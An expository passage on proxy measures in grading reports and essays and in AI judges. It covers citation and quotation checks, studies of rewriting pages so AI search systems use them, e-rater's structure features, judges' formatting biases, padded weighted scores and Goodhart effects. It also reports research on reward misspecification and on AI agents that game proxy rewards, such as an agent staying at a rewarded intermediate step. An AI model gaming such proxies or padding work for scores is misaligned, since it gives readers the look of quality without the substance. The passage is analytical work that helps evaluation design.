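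Telling a judge to ignore citations can also make it miss real differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues tested increasingly strict versions of this instruction on pairs of correct answers in which the one without citations explained its evidence more completely. Two people preferred the more complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. The strictest instructions stopped the judges from choosing the weaker answer with citations, but also made them call ties when one answer was better.

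A two-step method worked better. A model first rewrote both answers without showing their sources, but kept details such as how complete the evidence was. It then compared the rewritten versions and chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases. The method requires a second call to the model.

Citations can also be evidence of quality, as long as people who do careful work are more likely to include them. Suppose half of all answers are well supported, and that 80% of the well-supported answers have citations, compared with 40% of the others. The chance that an answer with citations is well supported is then:

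(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

If good answers cite sources more often than bad ones, a reader with no time to check the citations would be right to prefer an answer that has them. But if writers learn that readers prefer answers with citations and add them to every answer, citations no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, and the reader's chance of picking the better answer falls back to 50%.

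The value of a reference as evidence therefore depends on where it comes from. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight leading computer science conferences and found 739 that were invalid, about one in 3,000. When they asked 13 AI models for references, about half of the 331,809 they received were invalid. Readers could safely assume that a work cited in the conference papers existed, though not that it supported the claim, but they would often have been wrong to assume that a work cited by the models existed. The assumption is becoming slightly less safe for conference papers too, as 1.61% of those from 2025 had at least one invalid reference, compared with an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024.

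## What does the number of quotations show?

A quotation is easier to check than an ordinary citation, because a reader can search the source for the exact words. If the words are there, the writer probably copied them from the source, or from another text that quoted it, rather than inventing them. But a match doesn't show that the passage is relevant, that it represents the source fairly or that the writer understood it.

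A count of quotations shows even less, since a program can count quotation marks without opening any source. Quotation marks also enclose titles, dialogue and ironic words. Ellis Page's 1967 trial counted the marks without checking what they enclosed, and the counts were little help in predicting teachers' judgements. There is less direct evidence on quotation counts in grading than on citations. Researchers have more often studied whether adding quotations makes AI search systems use a web page more, and whether an essay's overlap with a source predicts its grade.

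### Checking a quotation by string matching

The street-tree paragraph quotes Lindqvist (2020) as warning that "a neglected sapling gives no shade to anyone for years". A program can check this by string matching, which means searching for one sequence of characters inside another:

1. It extracts the words between the quotation marks.
2. It obtains the full text of the source.
3. It removes unimportant differences between the two texts, such as capital letters and line breaks.
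4. It searches the source for the quoted words in the same order.

An exact search can reject an honest quotation, for example if the writer has replaced a few words with dots or a scanner has misread a letter. Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences. A simple version compares the quotation with the most similar passage in the source:

similarity = 1 − (words changed, added or removed ÷ words in the quotation)

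Suppose the program accepts any quotation that is at least 90% similar to the source. Lindqvist's warning has ten words, so it would still pass with one word misspelt. But "a neglected sapling gives good shade to anyone for years" would also pass, although it means the opposite of the original.

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had an AI search system's language model supply the exact passage behind each of its citations, then used fuzzy matching to locate those passages in the source pages. Most came from the main text, and few from titles, headings or page descriptions. String matching suits this task well because the researchers wanted to know where a passage came from, not whether the model had used it fairly.

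Even an exact quotation can mislead if the writer cuts its context. Suppose Lindqvist also writes, "Street trees are a waste of public money if nobody waters them in their first three summers." An opponent of tree planting could report that, according to Lindqvist, "street trees are a waste of public money". The quotation appears word for word in the source, so the program accepts it. But the opponent has removed the condition and turned advice about watering into an argument against planting. To notice this, a person or an AI judge has to read the whole sentence and decide whether it supports the claim.

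### The Generative Engine Optimization study

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether website owners could edit their pages so that AI search systems would use them more, a practice the paper called generative engine optimization. The study was published at a conference in 2024, and it is now mainly of historical interest because its main experiment used GPT-3.5.

For each of 1,000 test questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer with a citation after each sentence. They then picked one of the five sources at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, and generated the answer again. They tested nine kinds of rewriting separately, including adding quotations, citations or statistics and making the text more fluent.

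The main measure was the source's share of the answer, with earlier sentences counting for more:

weight of a sentence = number of words × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)

A source's share is the weight of the sentences that cite it, divided by the total for all five sources. If an answer has five equally long sentences and each cites a different source, every source has 20% of the words. After weighting, the source cited first has a 29% share and the one cited last has 13%.

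Adding quotations worked best of the nine methods. It raised the rewritten source's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. In a second measure, GPT-3.5 rated seven aspects of the source's role in the answer, such as its relevance and influence. This score, rescaled to match the first measure, rose from 19.3 to 24.7. The researchers also tested 200 questions on Perplexity, a commercial AI search system, by uploading the sources as files. Adding quotations raised the share there from 24.1% to 29.1%.

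Aggarwal and colleagues summarized their results as a boost in visibility of "up to 40%". Their experiment did not test whether a search engine would find the page, because the model always received all five sources. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, notes that people nevertheless often repeat the figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

Visibility in an answer also doesn't measure quality. Nobody checked whether the rewritten pages had become more accurate, and there is reason to think they hadn't. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to add quotations "even though fake and artificial", but not to distort the original information. The model had only the page to work from, so it probably invented many of the quotations. String matching against the supposed source would have exposed an invented quotation, but the AI search system had no such check.

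A page can also gain visibility only if others lose it, because the five shares always add up to 100%. The average stays at 20% even if every page adds quotations. When Aggarwal and colleagues added quotations to all five pages, the visibility of Google's fifth result roughly doubled, while that of its top result fell by 23%. They present this as good news for small websites, which often rank low. But a website may gain nothing if its competitors also add quotations.

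### Later tests of added quotations

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) repeated much of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It used test questions from the original study but pages from a different collection. The table shows the rewritten page's average share of the answer.

| Change to the page | GPT-3.5 (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Gemini (Wu and colleagues) |
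|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| Statistics added | 25.2% | 19.9% |
| Citations added | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Quotations added | 27.2% | 23.1% |
| Fluency improved | 24.7% | 23.7% |

Quotations still helped, but the gain was less than half as large, and improving fluency worked slightly better. Improving fluency also worked better than adding quotations on two other sets of questions, one about research topics and one about shopping. A model that adds quotations to a page may also make the prose more fluent, so some of the gain may not come from the quotations. Martinez recommends comparing each change with a placebo edit of similar length, which would help separate the two effects.

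*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2025) found that adding quotations to a page had practically no effect on how early an answer cited it. The study used three sets of questions and three sets of requests for product recommendations. With GPT-4o-mini, the average change ranged from 0.19 places later to 0.06 places earlier, depending on the set. Neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a statistically significant improvement. By comparison, putting the page first among the sources given to GPT-4o-mini moved its citation forward by 0.70 to 2.77 places.

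Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2023 study to the different measures. This is plausible, because an answer can contain more words about a page without citing it any earlier. Their claim that the earlier study's position-adjusted scores show a general decrease is less convincing. Those scores were slightly lower than the plain word counts, but adding quotations raised both by similar amounts, 41% and 43%.

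Kim and colleagues tested the whole search process, using a system that searched 171,003 web pages and passed only the top ten results to the language model, GPT-5-mini. Adding quotations to a page's main text lowered the chance that the answer would cite it from 50% to 47%. The likely reason is that 10% of the rewritten pages dropped out of the top ten, so the model never received them. Among the pages that stayed, the citation rate was about 52% (47 ÷ 90). The test included only pages that were in the top ten before the rewriting, so no pages could move into the top ten to offset those that dropped out.

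When Kim and colleagues applied the quotation method only to titles, headings and descriptions, the citation rate rose to 53%. But the method did not always add a quotation. It changed one title from "Panel Clarifies Advice" to "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance", which contains more of the words somebody might search for.

*Think Before Writing* (2026) reports that earlier rewriting methods made pages less visible on all three AI systems it tested. With GPT-4o-mini, simple rewriting rules gave pages a visibility of 10.9% to 12.2%, compared with 13.3% for unchanged pages. A more elaborate method from Wu and colleagues also did worse than no rewriting, although it had easily come first in their own tests. *Think Before Writing* also found that its own new method worked best, as did Kim and colleagues with theirs, so all these comparisons need some caution.

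Martinez, who reviewed 45 studies, argues that the findings are compatible. Making text easier to quote can help a page once the model has received it, but it can also make the page harder to find. An AI judge already has the text it is grading, so the experiments with a fixed set of sources resemble grading more closely than those with a full search. But a model that uses more of a page in its answer would not necessarily give that page a higher mark.

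### How essay scorers measure the use of sources

Some writing tests give students a source and grade how well they use it. In one ETS test for non-native speakers of English, students read a passage and hear a lecture, then summarize the lecture and explain how it challenges the passage. *Content Importance Models for Scoring Writing From Sources* (Beigman Klebanov, Madnani and colleagues, 2014) examines 85,252 of these essays on 116 topics.

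Their simplest measure was the share of an essay's words that also occurred in the lecture. It had a correlation of 0.24 with human scores. Its weakness is that almost every essay about a lecture on fish farming will contain the word "fish". The researchers therefore used a separate set of graded essays to give each lecture word a weight:

weight of a word = share of good essays that use it − share of weak essays that use it

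Suppose 95% of good essays and 94% of weak ones use "fish". Its weight is only 0.01. If 50% of good essays and 20% of weak ones use "poultry", its weight is 0.30. The essay's score is then:

source-use score = total weight of the lecture words in the essay ÷ words in the essay

This raised the correlation to 0.54. The highest-weighted words for the fish-farming lecture included "poultry", "endangered", "edible" and "chemicals", which relate to specific arguments in the lecture.

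The researchers also tried matching longer sequences of words, which is closer to looking for quotations. With the same kind of weighting, the correlation fell to 0.42 for two-word sequences, 0.32 for three and 0.21 for four. One reason is that each four-word sequence is rare, so its weight is hard to estimate. Beigman Klebanov and colleagues also cite evidence that better writers paraphrase more, so software that looks for exact phrases will miss some of the best uses of a source.

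This research led to the source-use feature in the 2016 version of e-rater. Cahill and colleagues describe the feature as measuring how well source material "is integrated into the response". If the feature works like the published formula, this description is too generous, because the formula checks which words an essay shares with the lecture, not what the essay says with them. A student could use all the right words and still wrongly claim that the lecture supported the passage. The same problem affects software that grades answers in subjects such as biology. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani note that most such programs compare an answer with others that people scored highly, rather than checking the facts.

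Mistakes matter less when the software only gives advice. ETS's Writing Mentor (Burstein, Elliot et al., 2018) gives students automated feedback on their use of sources, and a student can ignore a wrong comment.

The difference between copying and integrating a source is easiest to see with a single sentence. Suppose Lindqvist writes, "A young street tree needs 50 litres of water a week." Three students use it in their essays:

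- **Copying:** A young street tree needs 50 litres of water a week.
- **Quoting:** Lindqvist (2020) writes that "a young street tree needs 50 litres of water a week".
- **Integrating:** Lindqvist's (2020) figure of 50 litres per tree means that a city planting 1,000 trees must supply 50,000 litres a week, so it should budget for watering before it plants.

String matching can identify the copied sentence, because it matches the source but has no quotation marks. If quotations are counted, only the student who quoted gets credit. Simple word overlap favours copying and quoting over integrating, even though only the third student has used the figure to make an argument. The student who quoted could also make an argument by adding a sentence about the city's budget, but the number of quotations would still be one.

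## What does following a required structure show?

A structure check can test whether a required part is present, whether it is in the right place and format, and whether it serves its purpose. Finding a heading doesn't show what is under it, just as counting quotations doesn't show whether a writer has used them well.

Suppose a journal requires every paper to have a section headed "Limitations" just before the conclusion. Marsh, in the study of street trees, measured pavements in one city at midday. Anyone who wants to know how much trees cool the air needs to know this. Marsh could write either of these passages:

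- **Stock version**, under the required heading: "Like all studies, this one has limitations. Readers should interpret the results with care, and more research is needed."
- **Specific version**, in the middle of the findings and without a heading: "We measured pavements, not the air, and only at midday, so these results do not show how much trees cool the air."

| Test | Stock version | Specific version |
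|---|---|---|
| The paper discusses limitations | Yes | Yes |
| The passage has the right heading and position | Yes | No |
| The passage explains how the findings could mislead | No | Yes |

A program that searches for the heading would accept the stock version and report that the other paper had no limitations section. An AI judge could recognize that the stock version names no limitation. The journal might therefore require at least one specific limitation. Marsh could satisfy that rule by admitting that the study took place only in June, and still say nothing about the pavements. The judge would have to compare the section with the rest of the paper to notice the omission. If Marsh's thermometers were faulty and the paper never mentioned it, no judge could find the problem from the text alone.

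### E-rater's organization and development features

Essay-scoring programs have long given structure a large share of the score. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes how ETS's program measured it. The program first divided an essay into discourse elements: introductory material, a thesis, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. It learned to recognize these from essays that people had labelled, and it could also label a sentence as irrelevant.

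The organization feature compares these elements with a minimum five-paragraph essay. That essay has an introduction, three paragraphs that each make and support one main point, and a conclusion. One version of the feature looks for eight elements, namely a thesis, three main points, three supporting ideas and a conclusion:

organization = required elements found − 8

An essay with all eight scores 0, and an essay with none scores −8. A fourth main point adds nothing. The development feature is an average length:

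development = total words in the discourse elements ÷ number of discourse elements

Suppose one pupil argues for planting street trees with two main points, the danger of heatwaves and the cost of air conditioning, and supports both with good evidence. The essay has six of the eight elements, so it scores −2 for organization. Another pupil writes that trees are green, that they are tall and that everybody likes them, and adds a supporting sentence to each point. That essay scores 0, the maximum. The second pupil could also raise the development score by adding 20 empty words to every element.

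In ETS's description, discourse elements depend on the function of the sentences, and one paragraph can contain several. Perelman mistakenly treats the elements as paragraphs, which would mean that a pupil could improve the organization score by adding paragraph breaks. The limit of three main points prevents a long essay from gaining indefinitely. That limit may not have lasted, since Crossley, Kyle and colleagues (2014), in *Linguistic microfeatures to predict L2 writing proficiency*, cite a 2010 description in which organization is simply the number of discourse elements.

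According to the same description, organization and development together made up 61% of the e-rater score. They generally had the highest weights in the 2006 version too. The two features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question had an average combined weight of 15%.

Perelman expects machine scoring to encourage the five-paragraph essay, which he calls a "cognitive straightjacket". The formula supports this criticism, because the program measures every essay against the five-paragraph model. A pupil with two strong points loses marks for lacking a third, and one whose argument needs five gets no credit in this feature for the last two.

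The template has some value for beginners, since a pupil with half an hour and no plan will probably write a better essay with three points in mind than with none. Attali and Burstein designed the feature for persuasive and informative essays, and present it as only one possible way to use the discourse elements. The template does harm when pupils look for any three ideas that will fill the spaces instead of asking which ideas support their thesis.

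ETS's own researchers were dissatisfied with how e-rater measured structure. In *Evaluating the Construct-Coverage of the e-rater Scoring Engine AES*, Quinlan, Higgins and Wolff (2009) cite analyses suggesting that the program captured low-level aspects of writing, such as sentence complexity and vocabulary. They recommend developing measures of content and organization, although e-rater already had a feature called organization.

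### Formatting experiments with AI judges

AI judges don't need a template to have preferences about structure. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured these preferences with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. The right verdict was a tie. Soumik showed the formatted answer first in some pairs and second in others, and calculated:

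preference for Markdown = share of verdicts for Markdown − share of verdicts for plain prose

A judge would score 1 if it always chose Markdown and 0 if it had no preference. Soumik measured the preference for length in the same way, using 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
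|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred formatted answers but slightly preferred shorter ones, so a developer who corrects only for length would miss its main bias. The judges could still recognize missing content. When Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

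A preference for formatting may be reasonable if headings and lists make an answer easier to read. Soumik therefore asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that these four judges are biased and that readability does not explain their choices. This conclusion is convincing for a judge that chooses Markdown 97% of the time but less certain for one at 73%, because two people and 30 pairs give only a rough estimate of what readers prefer.

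Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. A longer prompt that also included a five-part rubric, run in both orders, reversed most or all of this reduction, with preferences of 0.74 for Gemini and 0.73 for Claude. Soumik recommends giving both answers the same formatting before the judge sees them, which removes the difference.

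Newer judges also react to formatting, though not all in the same direction. Ballı put a single bullet point in front of an answer, changed nothing else, and asked judges which version was more faithful to a source text (*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, July 2026). The table shows how often each judge chose the version with the bullet. The ranges cover English and Turkish answers.

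| Judge | Answers of one or two words | Answers of 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 89–90% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24–43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0–2% | 0% |

Adding a bullet can't make an answer more faithful, so none of these preferences is relevant to the question. But the two versions always appeared in the same order, so a bias toward the first or second answer could explain part of the results, including Gemini's near-total preference for plain text. The longer answers were all in Turkish and came from a different model than the short Turkish ones, so length may not be the only reason for DeepSeek's reversal. A single bullet is also unusual formatting, since lists normally have more than one item, so these results don't show that newer Gemini models would prefer plain prose to a well-organized page.

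Many of the short answers were short because a setting in Ballı's software had accidentally cut them to about two words. The resulting nonsense made one judge look much worse in Turkish than in English. This false result persisted through a tenfold increase in the number of questions and a controlled experiment. Ballı discovered the fault only by reading the answers.

### Structure in long research reports

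A longer report has more structure that can raise an AI judge's score. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry question about simulating an electric field around a molecule whose orientation is uncertain. The answer was well organized, ran to about 12,000 tokens, or word fragments, and gave plenty of background on the software. But it spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the difficult part of the question. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it an overall score of 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Like Marsh's stock version, the answer had the expected parts but did not serve its purpose. Chen and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

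In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which mistakes are common. They collected 866 reports by deep research agents and other AI systems and arranged them into 331 comparisons, of which 160 had two reports, 138 had three and 33 had four. To decide which report was best, AI models applied the rubrics of the two benchmarks that had supplied the questions. Three annotators, who had doctorates or were studying for them, checked the rankings. They initially agreed 63% of the time, and about 85% after discussing their differences.

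The researchers then examined 52 wrong judgements by three AI judges, taken from 20 difficult comparisons that they had picked by hand.

| Error | Wrong judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by criteria that were not in the rubric | 33 | 63.5% |
| Treating a true fact as invented | 4 | 7.7% |
| Overlooking missing or invented citations | 4 | 7.7% |
| Mistaking structure, length or formatting for depth | 4 | 7.7% |
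| Other | 7 | 13.5% |

In one of the citation errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a report with no references over one with 40. It praised specific details such as a "60.82% power reduction", even though it noted that the citations might not be real.

Four judgements are too few for a precise percentage. A language model sorted all the judges' errors into the same categories and attributed 5.5% to structure and length and 8.8% to citations. Both estimates for structure and length are probably too low for ordinary use. The researchers kept only groups of reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, not counting web addresses, so a preference for long reports had little chance to affect the judgements. The categories also overlap, since a judge that rewards elaborate structure is often using a criterion that isn't in the rubric.

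The researchers' main example of this error compares two reports on Streamable HTTP, a method for exchanging data between AI systems and outside tools. One report was short and cited the official specification. The other was four times as long, with diagrams, code, many headings and performance figures from a single blog. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the longer one and gave its diagrams, code and headings as reasons. The shorter one scored higher on the rubric, 51.4 to 43.8, although one passage in the paper describes the longer one as better. The researchers' own 10% length limit should have excluded this pair, so the filter may have let other unequal pairs through.

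The most common error is judging by the wrong criteria, but what counts as wrong depends partly on how the right criteria are defined. One question asked how reinforcement learning compares with distillation for improving small language models. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's output. The rubric gave a third of its weight to why distillation works better. One report covered those reasons and earned 10 of the 18 available points. The other earned 6, but it had newer sources and concrete experimental results, and all three judges, who had not received the rubric, preferred it. A reader who wanted experimental findings might have agreed with them.

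Giving the judge the rubric should reduce such errors, and Chen and colleagues tested this with eight judge set-ups. On reports from one of the two benchmarks that Liu, Zhong and colleagues used, the rubric raised average agreement with human preferences from 55% to 71%. On a new collection of reports that kept their original layout, tables and figures, it raised agreement only from 42% to 48%. For the content of scientific surveys, it lowered agreement. A judge with a rubric still has to recognize the qualities it describes in a long document.

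### When structure is part of the quality

Structure helps readers. A council member who wants to know what a tree-planting scheme will cost can turn to the section headed "Costs". If that section is missing, the omission is obvious, whereas a gap in 20 pages of continuous prose is easy to overlook. Even Marsh's stock version has some use, because it shows a reviewer where to ask for a real limitation. An AI judge that prefers well-organized reports is therefore not always making a mistake.

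For some documents, following the required structure is part of the quality being assessed. A court may refuse a legal filing that lacks a signature or a required statement, however good the argument is. A program that checks for these parts measures something the filing needs, but it doesn't measure whether the argument would win.

A clinical trial can be reported completely even if its method is unsound. Many medical journals ask authors to follow CONSORT, a checklist of what the report of a randomized trial should include. Authors should explain, for example, how they assigned patients to treatments at random and how they kept staff from knowing the next assignment. Staff who know it might steer the sickest patients away from the new drug, which would make the drug look better than it is.

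Suppose one research team reports that its staff could see the list of assignments, while another team hid the list properly but forgot to mention it. The first team would score higher on a checklist that only covers whether the report describes the procedure, although the second ran the better trial. That score is useful to an editor who wants readers to be able to judge the trial for themselves, because readers can learn only from the first report whether the list was hidden. It would be a poor guide for a doctor deciding which trial to trust.

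The group behind CONSORT has said that the checklist should not be turned into a quality score. In 2010 it also warned that some authors might report what the checklist requires instead of what they did. A false statement that the allocation list was hidden would satisfy the checklist as well as a true one, and an editor with only the manuscript could not tell them apart.

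## What goes wrong when proxies are added into one weighted score?

A checklist becomes a score when somebody gives each item a weight and adds up the points. The result is an additive score:

total = (weight₁ × result₁) + (weight₂ × result₂) + …

Each result runs from 0 to 1, so a criterion's weight is the most points it can earn.

Suppose a city council commissions reports on whether to plant street trees and scores them out of 100. Software counts the citations, quotations and required sections. An expert who is always right judges each report's substance, meaning how soundly it answers the question. One writer works out what the trees would cost to water and how much they would cool the streets. Another spends most of their time on the parts that the software counts.

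| Criterion | Maximum | Sincere report | Padded report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Quotations | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Structure | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Substance | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 63 | 82 |

The padded report has half the substance, which loses it 12 points, but it gains 31 on the other criteria and wins by 19. This kind of compensation is often reasonable, since a good report shouldn't fail over a missing heading. It does harm here because the points that make up for the missing substance are easy to get.

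If the council doubled the maximum for substance to 60 and left the other maximums unchanged, the padded report would still score higher, by 94 to 87. The sincere report would score higher only if the maximum for substance were above 77.5, which is more than half of all the points available.

### Points per hour

Both writers worked for six hours. Suppose that full marks on each criterion would take the following times, and that points on each criterion rise at a constant rate with the hours spent on it until they reach the maximum.

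| Criterion | Maximum | Hours for full marks | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Citations | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Quotations | 20 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| Substance | 30 | 5 | 6 |

A writer gets the highest score by first completing the criterion with the most weight per hour of work, then moving on to the next, because any other plan spends time where it adds fewer points. Structure, citations and quotations take four hours and add 70 points. The last two hours go to substance and add 12, which produces the padded report. The sincere writer spent four hours on substance and two on everything else.

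Doubling the weight on substance raises its rate to 12 points per hour, which is still the lowest, so the best plan doesn't change. Substance earns more per hour than quotations only when its maximum passes 66.7 points, and then the plan changes abruptly. With a maximum of 70, the writer drops the quotations and spends three and a half hours on substance.

In practice, each extra point on a criterion rarely takes the same amount of time. The first few citations go to sources the writer has already read, and later ones need a search. A writer in this position would divide the time so that the last minute spent on each criterion added about the same amount to the weighted score. Doubling one criterion's weight would then shift some effort toward it, but how much would still depend on how long padding takes.

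The maxima do some good, because a writer who has reached them on the proxies can raise the score only by improving substance. If an AI system could add all the citations and quotations in a few minutes, a writer with six hours would have time to earn full marks on substance too. But if the council pays for any report that scores 70, the writer can stop before writing anything of substance, and the council pays nothing for the sincere report that scores 63.

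Without maxima, the writer in this example would never reach substance. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves something similar for an AI agent that collects rewards over time. In its main example, the agent earns a large reward for reaching the goal but must then spend a long time in a state that earns little. If the designer adds even a small reward for a step on the way, the agent can earn more on average by staying at that step forever. Citations are such a step because they are a means of supporting claims.

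Changing the weights can't fix every faulty score. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of AI agents trained on flawed rewards, uses the term "misweighting" for a reward that covers the right things in the wrong proportions. It describes a separate fault in which the flawed reward and the intended one use different measures of the same concept. The council may have misweighted its criteria, but it also counts citations when it wants well-supported claims. Giving the citation count a smaller weight would not make it measure whether claims are well supported.

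### Why several proxies may not correct one another

Designers sometimes combine several proxies in the hope that their errors will cancel out. This works if the errors are independent. Suppose each of three proxies typically misses the true quality by 10 points, and the council averages them. The typical error of the average is:

error of average = 10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ 3)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two proxies. If ρ is 0, the error falls from 10 points to 5.8. If ρ is 0.9, the error falls only to 9.7, so the second and third proxies add almost nothing.

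Padding makes the proxies' errors correlated. A writer can add the heading "Expert views" and, under it, the sentence "Okoro (2018) notes that 'shade is valuable'." This raises the scores for citations, quotations and structure together.

A trial on sincere reports wouldn't reveal this. Writers who use many quotations don't necessarily use many headings, so the counts' errors on those reports may be nearly independent, and the combined score may be better than any single count. To guard against padding, the council needs a measure that padding doesn't raise, such as citation precision, which falls when a writer adds irrelevant sources.

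### Four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal when people act on the measure. All four can affect the council's score, and they require different precautions.

Regressional Goodhart needs no padding. Suppose every writer is sincere, but some happen to choose a topic with a large literature and so cite more. The score is then quality plus noise, and the reports at the top tend to have had luck as well as merit. If quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate is:

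expected quality = average + (variance of quality ÷ variance of scores) × (score − average)

With an average of 50 and noise making up half the variance, a report that scores 82 has an expected quality of 66. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It calls the effect the easiest of the four to beat, because this kind of correction is standard statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant say the effect can't be avoided. These claims don't really conflict, because the correction gives the council a more accurate estimate of each report but lowers all the high scores by the same rule, so the same report stays on top.

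Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score is used outside the range in which anyone has checked it. The council might have set its weights using reports with one to four citations per 100 words, among which the more heavily cited ones were better. It would not know whether this holds for a report with 12. The benefit of extra citations may have been levelling off too slightly to notice in the original range. Or the relationship may change at some point, for example when every claim has a source and further citations can only repeat or distract. E-rater gave high marks in this way to BABEL's essays, which had more rare words than any student would use. A council can protect itself by having a person assess unusual reports instead of the formula.

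Causal Goodhart comes from the council's own intervention. In sincere reports, careful research produced both the citations and the sound conclusions. If the council now sends every writer a list of 40 references to include, the reports will gain citations without being better researched. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for AI answers. Informative answers may tend to be long, but choosing answers for their length makes them longer without making them better. The council could test for this effect by giving the list to half the writers and comparing the substance of the two groups' reports.

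Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody with a different goal. The padded report is an example, since its writer wanted the fee and the council wanted advice. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the reward itself creates the problem. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

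The effects often occur together. A writer who pads for the fee may also push the citation count far beyond the range that the council tested. The regressional effect is arguably not what Goodhart had in mind, since it appears even when nobody tries to control anything. It is still a useful baseline, because some disappointment with the top scorers is normal and doesn't prove that they cheated.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a measure is useless and strong when it does harm. Harm is more likely when the gap between the measure and the goal has a long-tailed distribution, meaning that very large gaps are more common. An unlimited citation count could easily have a long tail, because a few reports may contain hundreds of references. The council's maximum of 30 points for citations keeps the gap small, but a small gap was still enough to put the padded report first.

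### Paying only for what can be measured

Economists found this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay by results. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

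In their simplest model, a worker divides attention between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The model makes three main assumptions:

- The worker's effort costs the same whichever task it goes to.
- The worker is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage.
- The job is worth nothing if the worker completely neglects the unmeasured task.

Under these assumptions, the best bonus is zero. If the employer pays any bonus for the measured task, the worker earns more by shifting attention to it, and will do so until the other task gets none. With a fixed wage, the worker gains nothing by favouring either task and will divide the time as the employer instructs. The result holds even for a worker who doesn't mind financial risk. By this reasoning, the council might do better to pay a fixed fee and tell writers what it wants to know.

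When attention doesn't shift so completely, a smaller bonus may be best. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula amounts to this:

best bonus per hour = value of an hour on the measured task − (value of an hour on the unmeasured task × hours lost from it)

Suppose an extra hour on citations is worth £20 to the council but takes half an hour from checking the argument, which is worth £60 an hour. The best bonus for citations would then be £20 − (£60 × 0.5) = −£10. But a writer could avoid a penalty for citations, or collect a reward for having fewer, by deleting them. The council should therefore pay nothing for citations, even though they have some value.

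But if finding sources makes it easier to check the argument, a bonus for citations leads the writer to do more of both, and the council should pay more than the citations alone are worth. This also depends on the writer being willing to work without a bonus, which is plausible for a teacher or a professional researcher. An AI model trained on a checklist has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because the score is what shapes its behaviour.

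### Optimizing an incomplete list

The council's list at least includes substance. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a list leaves out something people care about and a powerful system optimizes for the rest.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they measure only revenue and engagement. Users' attention is limited, so the four values can't all be high at once. In the model, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7 and can't fall below 0.

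| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Revenue and engagement were too low at first, so moving attention to them raises the true total from 16 to 20. But the measured total can still grow, so the optimizer continues until it has taken all the attention from diversity and well-being, which leaves the site worse than it began. A designer who checked the results only at the midway point would have judged the measure a success.

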